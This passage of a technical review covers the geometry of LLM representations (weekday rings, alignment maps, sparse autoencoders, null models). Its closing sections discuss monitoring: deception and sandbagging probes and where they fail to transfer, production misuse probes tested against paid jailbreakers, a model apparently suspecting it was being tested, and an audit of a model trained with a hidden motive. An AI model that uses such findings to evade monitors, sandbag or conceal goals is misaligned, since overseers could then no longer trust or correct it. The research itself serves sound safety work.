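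They then measured how strongly layer 28 responds to tiny changes at each point in and around the ring. Sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each day, which stretched inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. These regions resemble the activation plateaus that others have found in language models.

The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is at points between days than at the days themselves.

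| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The spokes are clear in two of the models for movement along the ring, but faint overall. In GPT-2 XL they hardly exist in any other direction. Part of the effect comes from the scores for the weekday names, though a weaker sevenfold pattern remains without those scores.

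Uneven sensitivity alone wouldn't rule out a continuous ring, so they also looked for inputs that should fall between two days. They first used sentences that gave a clock time and a weekday. Of the variation due to the hour, 99.8 percent lay outside the plane of the ring. The shifts within the plane were systematic but at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

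Next they tried to change the predicted time by moving along the ring. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded which hour it predicted. Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then pushed the activation equally far in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, and the prediction changed by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other. So the model does represent the time of day, but in a direction off the ring. This is the strongest result in the study, because it compares edits of the same size on the same prompts.

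The space between days on the ring could also represent uncertainty. If the model assigns some probability to a flight leaving on Monday and some to Wednesday, its activation might lie partway between the two days, as it would in Shai and colleagues' belief triangles. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the probabilities of the two days became more equal, activations moved towards the centre of the ring by 21 to 27 percent, and mostly stayed near the line from the centre to one day or the other.

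This result is weaker. For days two apart, activations were on average about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, compared with 0.25 for points scattered evenly around the ring. The researchers also read these activations at the final full stop, but in natural text they could barely decode the day at any token after the weekday.

Finally, the researchers collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday, and recorded the activation at that last word. At first the points for each day seemed to spread into the gaps between days. To see why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The spread within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters, which showed that context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

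### Why the layer matters

Using the same model and curve-fitting method, Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth changes in output, while Gupta and colleagues got steps. The results differed because Wurgaft and colleagues edited the answer position at layer 28, while Gupta and colleagues edited the weekday token at layer 2. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results when they tried both edits on the original arithmetic questions.

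The depth of the edit explains much of this. At the end of a model, the log odds between two days are a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so any gradual path from one day to the next changes the odds gradually. This is roughly true at layer 28, which is close to the end. An edit at layer 2 passes through many more layers, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that plateaus sharpen with each layer. A late edit should therefore produce smooth output whether or not the model treats the week as continuous.

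The two edits also change different things. At layer 2, a decoder reading the answer position gets the answer right 12 percent of the time, no better than the 14 percent expected from guessing. Its accuracy doesn't pass 80 percent until layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues were therefore moving an answer the model had already worked out, while Gupta and colleagues were moving the day in the question. If later layers have to turn that day into a whole number, it would make sense for them to round it to the nearest day. But that can't be the full explanation, because the steps also appear in sentences that involve no arithmetic.

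Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only one ring. Weekdays have only seven values, so they were more likely to look discrete than colours would be. The high sensitivity between days could be specific to the curve they fitted. It is also uncertain whether low sensitivity marks the regions a model normally uses, because nobody fully understands what causes plateaus.

Their choice of text is another limitation because every web excerpt ended in the name of a day. The sample therefore could not include "weekend", the one word that Engels and colleagues had found between two days.

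### Which claims survive

| Claim | Verdict | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months lie in calendar order around a ring | Holds | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and 3.1 |
| Later layers read the day from the ring at its own token | Holds | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Word statistics are enough to produce the ring | Holds for months, untested for weekdays | A small autoencoder, word embeddings |
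| The model adds by turning around the ring | Fails | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Moving along the ring gives answers in order | Holds near the output | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Positions between days stand for times of day | Fails | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Positions between days express doubt | Probably fails | Llama-3.1-8B |

Most of the surviving evidence fits the linear account, which can describe the ring as seven directions that share a plane because of the words that the day names appear alongside. The steps between days are closer to what the polytope account predicts. The manifold account correctly describes the order of the days and the path to take when steering the answer, but its most distinctive claim, that positions along the curve represent values, has failed for the time of day.

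The word "weekend" would make a good next test. Gupta and colleagues found only seven quiet regions in Mistral, but they mapped layer 2, and "weekend" appeared between Saturday and Sunday at layer 8. An eighth quiet region at layer 8 would mean that the ring can hold another separate state, while a gradual response from Saturday through "weekend" to Sunday would mean that at least part of the ring is continuous.

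## How a geometry can be fitted after the fact

The activations of Llama-3.1-8B do contain the weekday ring, but the model doesn't add by turning around it. Researchers learned this only by running tests that could have shown the claim about addition to be false. A shape can fit activations well for reasons that have little to do with the network's computation. The method may be flexible enough to fit anything, or it may be able to produce only one kind of shape. Chance may produce the same pattern. Or researchers may have changed the claim after an earlier version failed.

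### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

An interchange intervention needs an alignment map to identify which part of an activation holds which variable. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear, so it could miss a curved or layered code. Nothing in the idea of a successful swap requires a linear map, however. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any map that can be inverted. They proved that a network then implements every algorithm that solves its task, under five assumptions:

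- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network answers correctly.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold well enough in real language models.

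The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network that adds three numbers starts by adding the first two. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can assign each input a code number, such as 0.17 for (1, 2, 3) and 0.52 for (4, 5, 6), and write that number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, which is enough to compute any variable of any algorithm.

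Swapping the coordinate that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers gives (0.52, 0.17), a mixture that no input produces. Whoever builds the map can therefore translate this mixture back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts. A rival hypothesis, that the network stores only the first number, predicts 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and a different map would confirm it on the same network. There are always unused activations, because there are uncountably many activations and only countably many inputs.

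Such a map might exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as alignment maps. The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate variables were easiest to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps the fall disappeared, and accuracy was above 80 percent even for a network with random weights. Accuracy for one proposed algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, stayed near 50 percent with every map, and the researchers think this was because their maps were too small.

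The next experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "Kristi gave it to", the model should name the other person. The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, at every size tested. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since they can't do the task. Most likely, the maps had learned to do the task themselves.

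Training changed how complex the map had to be. In the version with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training to the end. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. Linear maps came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. The complexity of the simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the score of any one map.

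Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume that the network stores its variables linearly, which is what they wanted to test. If they allow every map, they are guaranteed to succeed, so success means nothing. Any choice in between trades accuracy against complexity, and nobody has a principled way to set that trade-off. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and didn't settle it. Linear maps aren't completely reliable either, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

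The dilemma is most serious for general-purpose maps. The onion edit can express only a narrow family of codes and often failed on the small GRUs that received blanks, so its success elsewhere is some evidence. Kim's evidence for a non-linear refusal feature is more vulnerable because it relies on a flexible learned map. The better the same kind of map would work on a copy of the model with random weights, the weaker this evidence is.

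### Tools that presuppose a shape

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of directions, whatever shape the activations have. Its encoder, which chooses the directions to use, adds further assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, identified these for three common designs by working out where in activation space each of the encoder's units switches on. (Hindupur later led the study of number comparison in Qwen.)

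| Design | Which readings it keeps | Where a unit is on | Which concepts suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those above zero | One side of a flat wall | Concepts that a flat wall separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | One side of a flat wall | Concepts that a flat wall separates from the rest |
| TopK | The k largest | A set of pyramid-shaped wedges | Concepts that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions |

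The first test used clusters of points in a plane, some near the origin and some further out. No straight line could separate the near clusters from the rest. A unit's F1 score for a cluster is 1 if the unit responds to every point in the cluster and to nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a far cluster but never above about 0.5 on a near one. In a second test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK could explain 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

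A ReLU autoencoder would fail on an onion code in the same way, because no flat boundary separates the possible values of the second token. A researcher who relied on this tool could conclude that the network had not retained the second token.

Hindupur and colleagues also built their own design, SpaDE, whose units respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on activations from an image model its units were the most specialised of the four designs. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, so its success is no better evidence for clusters than a ReLU autoencoder's success is for directions. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of matching the tool to the data, and don't recommend it for every purpose.

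Autoencoders can also reconstruct a curve accurately without making it visible to the user. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to capture a curve. An autoencoder can use a small, fixed group of directions that span the space containing the curve, with all of them active at every point. Or it can tile the curve, using different directions for different stretches. The researchers trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found a messy mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more directions than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, switching on once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

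Someone reading these features one at a time would see separate detectors and no curve. This might explain why Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features. They grouped autoencoder directions by the angles between them, but directions that cover parts of the same curve don't have to point in similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features on three known shapes, using angles failed to recover the correct groups. The two best methods used information about which features were active together.

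### Good scores from random parts

Sparse autoencoders can miss the true features even when the linear account is correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as features do in real models. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction and a failure to find clean directions are therefore both weak evidence about whether the linear account is correct.

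On real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B, the researchers replaced parts of the autoencoder with random values that training could not change, or could change only within limits. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. One baseline let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it was not fully random. Even so, the scores can't show that training found the model's own features.

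In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell close to chance.

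Heap and colleagues suspect that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and that a random network largely preserves it. The autoencoder may then describe the text correctly without revealing anything the network learned. Trained and random models did differ on another measure. In later layers, features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Random controls also give clearer results in some other settings. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

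### Patterns that need no explanation

A null model is an artificial data set that lacks the structure in question. Running a method on it shows what the method would report even without that structure. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. LLaMA-2 7B's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, and a typical random pair is within about one degree of a right angle. Golechha and Nandi's objection to the evidence for the causal inner product is based on this arithmetic.

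The causal inner product adds to the problem because it is the ordinary dot product after whitening, which stretches and squeezes a cloud of points until it spreads equally in all directions. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) points out that some properties of whitened data hold by arithmetic. The points average zero, their coordinates are uncorrelated, and their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, all of which would also be true of noise. Lee and colleagues also mention a result by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular when no separable concepts are involved.

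A good control here is a clone, a set of random points with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, put through the same steps. Comparing the real points with the clone also cancels distortions a researcher might not anticipate. For example, whitening 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions reduces the standard deviation of their lengths from 0.707 to 0.649. A researcher could mistake this reduction for a discovery, but it would appear in the clone too.

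Some controls are too easy to beat. In later work, Park and colleagues reported that the vector "mammal" minus "animal" is nearly perpendicular to "animal". With a random vector r in place of "animal", the right angle disappears. But r is almost perpendicular to "mammal", so the dot product of "mammal" − r with r is about −|r|², which can't be zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that this contrast is largely trivial. A harder test would use the vector for an unrelated but equally common word that often appears near "mammal".

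Curves can also appear in plots without any special mechanism. Suppose a network has six perpendicular directions and represents five sizes by switching on two neighbouring directions for each: the first and second for "tiny", the second and third for "small", and so on up to "huge". Every direction is an ordinary yes-or-no feature. Principal component analysis gives these coordinates:

| Size | First component | Second component |
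|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Small | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| Medium | 0 | −1.02 |
| Large | −0.87 | −0.20 |
| Huge | −0.87 | 0.71 |

The points form a neat U, and the two components account for 80 percent of the variance. The U appears because only neighbouring sizes overlap. Almost any ordered concept meets this condition, so a U in a plot confirms little beyond the order. The U-shaped arrangement of numbers in GPT-2, which turned out not to affect the output, may be an example. The choice of prompts can make such plots even tidier. Bhalla and colleagues wrote sentences that differed mainly in one concept, such as a temperature, so the main components were almost certain to follow it. They therefore backed up their plots with steering experiments.

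Permutation tests of linearity can't show that the relation between activations and a feature is straight, because they reject only the claim that there is no relation. The researcher fits a linear probe, shuffles the labels many times, refits the probe each time, and counts how often the shuffled labels do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the activations contain linearly readable information about the feature, and the probe's flexibility doesn't explain the result. But the relation could still be curved. If values are spread evenly along a quarter of a circle, a linear probe predicts their position along the arc with an R² of 0.999, and shuffled labels would give nearly zero, so the result would look like strong evidence for linearity even though the points lie on an arc.

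A test for straightness needs a straight line as its null model. The researcher scatters artificial points around the best-fitting line, with as much noise as the real data, and checks whether the real points bend more than the artificial ones.

### Changing the claim after a failure

Every account has changed to fit awkward results or could do so. Supporters of the linear account relabelled the discs in Othello, and Olah's revised definition of "linear" allows circles, which had been counterexamples. In the polytope account, dense walls did not mark where a lengthened activation changes its meaning, and later work defined regions by the network's behaviour instead. Momeni and colleagues added rotation to the onion code. A supporter of the manifold account can now describe the weekdays as seven states in order rather than a continuous ring.

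Improving a definition is fine, but the new version should make predictions that could turn out false. The spiral code made such predictions, and its edits worked better than the onion code's. Olah's definition also still rules out onion codes. By contrast, treating the mean and the spread in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment as one two-dimensional feature explains why their curves don't add, but so far it predicts nothing else.

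Lee and colleagues observe that physicists can collect evidence about one universe, while interpretability researchers study models that soon become outdated. This gives supporters of any account another way to dismiss a failure, by calling it a quirk of an old model. Successes in old models should then be weaker evidence too, though people are less likely to point that out.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a similar drift in how researchers judge autoencoders. Researchers originally wanted each feature to have one meaning. They later added measures of reconstruction, unused features, disentanglement and more, and justified them only after the fact. Zhang and Wang compare the new measures to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to make an Earth-centred model fit their observations. They propose fixing the purpose first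 and deriving the criteria from it.

Zhang and Wang also show that giving every feature equal weight, as most evaluations do, can hide a failure. A few features account for much of the total activation. When Zhang and Wang allowed for this, they found that the most heavily used features were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

### How far the remedies go

Untrained controls take little compute, but their results depend on how the weights are randomized. Heap and colleagues tried both the original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Networks with the new random weights behaved more like the trained models, so they make the stricter control. If a random network scores as well as a trained one, the structure may still be real, because it could come from the input text. An untrained control also can't show which of two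 shapes is right if both fit the trained network better than the untrained one.

Held-out data catch overfitting only if they differ from the fitting data in the right way. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low in a further experiment where the test sentences used names absent from training. To test a claim about shape, it makes sense to hold out whole values. A researcher could fit the weekday ring to six days and predict where the seventh should lie, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did with objects in the night sky.

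Deciding how much to penalize complexity is harder. One method from the debate about probes adds the bits needed to describe a probe to the bits needed to correct its errors. Another plots accuracy against complexity, so we don't have to choose a penalty when one account is more accurate at every level of complexity. But the result can depend on what we count. In the repeat task, the onion code is simpler than separate subspaces if we count directions, but more complex if we count the steps needed to read the fifth token.

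### A prediction that came out backwards

The remaining remedy is to fix the prediction in advance. The belief-state experiments did this by using a theory that determined the shape. In July 2026, an independent researcher, Larry Richards, also fixed the analysis and the rules for judging the result in a preregistered study, *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026). The study tested whether a model's activation space is more curved along meaningful directions.

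Holonomy is a measure of curvature. If you walk from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole, carrying an arrow that you never turn relative to the ground, the arrow will have rotated by 90 degrees when you return. On a flat surface it wouldn't have rotated. Richards carried a small frame around tiny loops in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B, using the next layer's response to define lengths and angles. He then divided the frame's rotation by the area of the loop.

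He compared planes spanned by two active autoencoder features with planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature, at 390 activations from Wikipedia text. He predicted more holonomy in the planes with two active features. Before inspecting the measurements, he committed to a sample size, a statistical model, a 25 percent threshold for a difference worth reporting, and four possible verdicts, including "undefined" for comparisons the data couldn't support. He revised the plan once, before collecting the experimental data, because he had estimated the variance at the wrong point in the network.

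The active planes had about a quarter less holonomy (95 percent interval, 14 to 36 percent). The result of a planned three-way comparison that included random planes was "undefined" because the activations extended much less far into the random planes than into the others.

Without the registration, Richards could easily have presented this result as a success for a different theory. He could have argued, for example, that the network treats the directions it uses most as nearly flat, which would suit the linear account. Instead, he lists explanations that have nothing to do with meaning, including that he chose the most strongly active pairs of features for the active planes. In a check after the fact, distortion in how the frame travels around the loop accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the difference. The loops were also centred on constructed activations, which may not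 resemble any that real text produces.

Preregistration therefore kept the verdict from being adjusted to fit the result, but it could not make the measurement easy to interpret. It also offers less protection in this field than in medicine, because anyone can privately test a public model before registering a prediction. That is unlikely here, because the result was the opposite of the prediction, and someone who had seen the data would presumably have predicted it correctly.

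### Breaking a tie

If two descriptions survive all of these tests, philosophers of science often appeal to explanatory virtues such as simplicity, breadth, and precision. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. On this view, a good explanation is shorter than the observations and lets someone reproduce or predict them. The paper adds that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

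They also require an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations at each layer, as well as its output. Evidence alone can then break an apparent tie between explanations. In the largest GRUs, for example, the way the gates close fits the subspace description and not the onion one.

In other cases, rival theories may really fit equally well. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which several algorithms align with the same network. The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku can be described well as either one curve or ten overlapping features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, think that a network's own mechanism provides a unique explanation to aim for.

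The best argument for simplicity is that a description with fewer adjustable parts has fewer ways to fit by luck, so a good fit is stronger evidence for it. But testing on held-out data already accounts for this advantage, and using simplicity again as a tie-breaker would count it twice. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, since a helix is one object in geometry but takes a long list of directions to describe with a sparse autoencoder.

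Networks also don't reliably learn the simple solution. McCann's bracket-checking transformer used far more regions than its task requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that their field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when the networks generalise. If the conjecture is false, preferring understandable explanations will favour wrong ones.

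The linear account has broader support, though partly because so many researchers have used only linear tools. A more precise description is worth testing first because it is easier to refute, but its precision doesn't make it more likely to be true.

Researchers can still choose to work with one description because it is more useful, as with Haiku's counting curve, but that doesn't necessarily make it the true one.

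## Which account matters for monitoring a model

A monitor checks a model during use and raises an alarm when the model or its user seems to be doing something harmful. A description of the activations can be useful for monitoring even if it isn't true. The monitor never changes an activation, so it depends on how activations form, not on how the model uses them. The description doesn't need to get their shape right either, because a linear probe only has to separate harmful cases from the rest with a flat boundary. Even on the weekday ring, a flat boundary can separate any single day from the other six.

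The hardest requirement for a monitor is accuracy on inputs that nobody has labelled. Formation holds only for a given set of inputs, and a deployed model will receive others. The monitor must also use little enough compute to run on every request, and its operators need to know where it fails. Many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026).

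### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four datasets from that study to test how well such a probe transfers to other kinds of deception. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's honest and deceptive responses to role-playing scenarios, then tested it on two kinds of deception involving insider trading and on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

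Their score is the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one insider-trading dataset the role-play probe scored 0.87, against 0.95 for a probe trained on that dataset. The other two were harder:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, whole activation | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Trained on role-play, components picked by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
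| Trained on role-play, components picked using test labels | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Trained on the test domain | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The bottom row shows that a linear probe can detect deception in both datasets. The role-play probe learned a direction that doesn't transfer to the other dataset, probably because it relied on surface features of the role-play texts.

To look for a better direction, Yoo and Skapars took the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. They added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on the new domain, but set the probe's weights from role-play data alone. Between 8 and 15 components were enough. A team building a monitor wouldn't have labels from the new domain, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't need them. A language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and rated how well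 the contrast would carry over to other settings. Keeping the 19 best-rated components closed 78 percent of the gap to the label-guided probe on the insider-trading reports but only 25 percent on sandbagging.

The role-play weights worked well once most of the components were removed. This suggests that the probe failed on new data because of irrelevant features rather than a curved deception feature, which could also cause such a failure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a search guided by test labels could partly have reconstructed the test domain's own direction. The study also covers only one layer of one fairly small model.

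### Probes on production models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested probes on their production models, though for misuse by people and not for deception by the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of every layer as the model writes. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe over all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running even a separate 4-billion-parameter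 model takes about 8 billion.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a large classifier on all traffic. People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability.

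This is a harder test than most held-out datasets, because the attackers were looking for inputs that the system would miss. But it tests the probe and the classifier together. A similar probe, used alone, let through about 1.4 percent of attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. That nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

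Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Reading every layer may be a simple way to avoid assuming a particular geometry. For example, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku lies on a strongly curved path early in the model and feeds a nearly linear decision later. A probe over all layers can use whichever form is easier to read. Cunningham and colleagues don't test whether this explains their result.

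In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained the probes in this table without long prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The bottom row shows a language model prompted to do the same job. All figures are percentages.

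| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

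The attention probes are non-linear. They pass each activation through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. This design helped somewhat on short attacks, but the ordinary attention probe still missed 88 percent of the long ones. A linear probe that used the highest moving average of its readings missed fewer than 2 percent, but it raised many false alarms. How a probe combines its readings across tokens therefore mattered far more here than whether each reading was linear. The best designs changed both, so the table can't show how much of their advantage comes from non-linearity, let alone whether any feature is curved.

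Training on long prompts can fix the same problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. Kramár and colleagues also combined the short-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the 8 percent of prompts where the probe's scores were least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

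Neither team built its probes on a sparse autoencoder. A probe on autoencoder features can use thresholds that a plain linear probe lacks, but it loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Several of the Gemini researchers belong to a Google DeepMind group that had already reported negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues from that group recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and adding complexity only when those fail.

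### What each account predicts a probe would miss

The manifold account implies that a probe trained on one part of a curve may fail further along it. Suppose a harmful property has six levels of severity, from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the network places them in order, 45 degrees apart, on a circle of radius 1. A team has examples of only levels 0 and 1, and trains a probe to separate them. The natural direction for the probe runs from level 0 to level 1, and the alarm sounds when an activation's projection onto that direction is above zero.

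| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reading | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 |

The probe works well on some levels that were not in its training data, but it gives the most severe cases the same reading as harmless ones. A linear probe trained on all six levels would make no mistakes, because one straight cut separates level 0 from the rest. Collecting training examples from the whole range would therefore fix the problem, and a non-linear probe may not be needed.

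Sarfati and colleagues saw local probes lose accuracy in this way, but they studied a small model and a harmless feature. In the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single linear probe works along the whole character-counting curve. The failures of the deception and misuse probes described above can all be explained without a curve.

If a model distinguishes stored items by their magnitude, as the onion account proposes, a linear probe could read the largest item but might fail on the others, however much data it was trained on. An ordinary non-linear probe might fail too, as it did on the small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. A monitor that relied on either probe might report the first item in a plan and miss the rest.

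So far, researchers have found this kind of code only in small recurrent networks. But the usual probes could not have found one in a language model, so the lack of examples there is only weak evidence that none exist.

The polytope account implies that a direction is reliable only in certain regions. Boundaries created by later layers don't matter for a monitor, because they affect what the network does with an activation, not the weighted sum that a probe computes from it. Boundaries created by earlier layers could matter, because an unfamiliar kind of input might activate different neurons in those layers, which could then represent the same property along a different direction.

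Language models have activation plateaus, but these reflect how later layers respond, so they don't show that a probe would fail. A failure caused by earlier regions would also be hard to recognise, because it would look like the drop that Yoo and Skapars measured. Telling the two explanations apart would take a further test, such as checking whether the probe's errors cluster among inputs that activate a particular set of neurons.

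Anthropic's J++ lens, an improved version of the J-lens, comes close to such a test. Its developers grouped each layer's activations into clusters, computed a separate linear map for each cluster, and combined the maps using learned weights. The weights mostly discarded clusters whose maps gave poor readings. The resulting lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The quality of readings therefore varies between regions, but the developers attribute this to noisy gradients, and the finished lens is still one linear map per layer.

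The linear account also has limits for monitoring. When many features are active at once, interference can distort a probe's reading even if every feature corresponds exactly to a direction. And a probe detects only the property in its labels, so it can't flag a danger that nobody labeled.

### Translating activations into text

One alternative needs neither labels nor a chosen geometry. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. Because both copies are full language models, the method can in principle describe a property whether the network stores it as a direction, a curve or a region.

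Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from safety tests of Claude. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 percent of the method's descriptions suggested that it suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26 percent on a set of programming problems and below 1 percent on real conversations. The low figure for real conversations is a useful control, but it doesn't settle whether Claude suspected a test, because the describing model might recognise that the material looks like a test even if Claude had not.

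In an auditing experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, it did so less than 3 percent of the time. The descriptions were a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of its attempts.

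The descriptions can also be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Checking the text exposes that kind of error, but it is harder to catch a description that attributes to the model a thought it didn't have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means.

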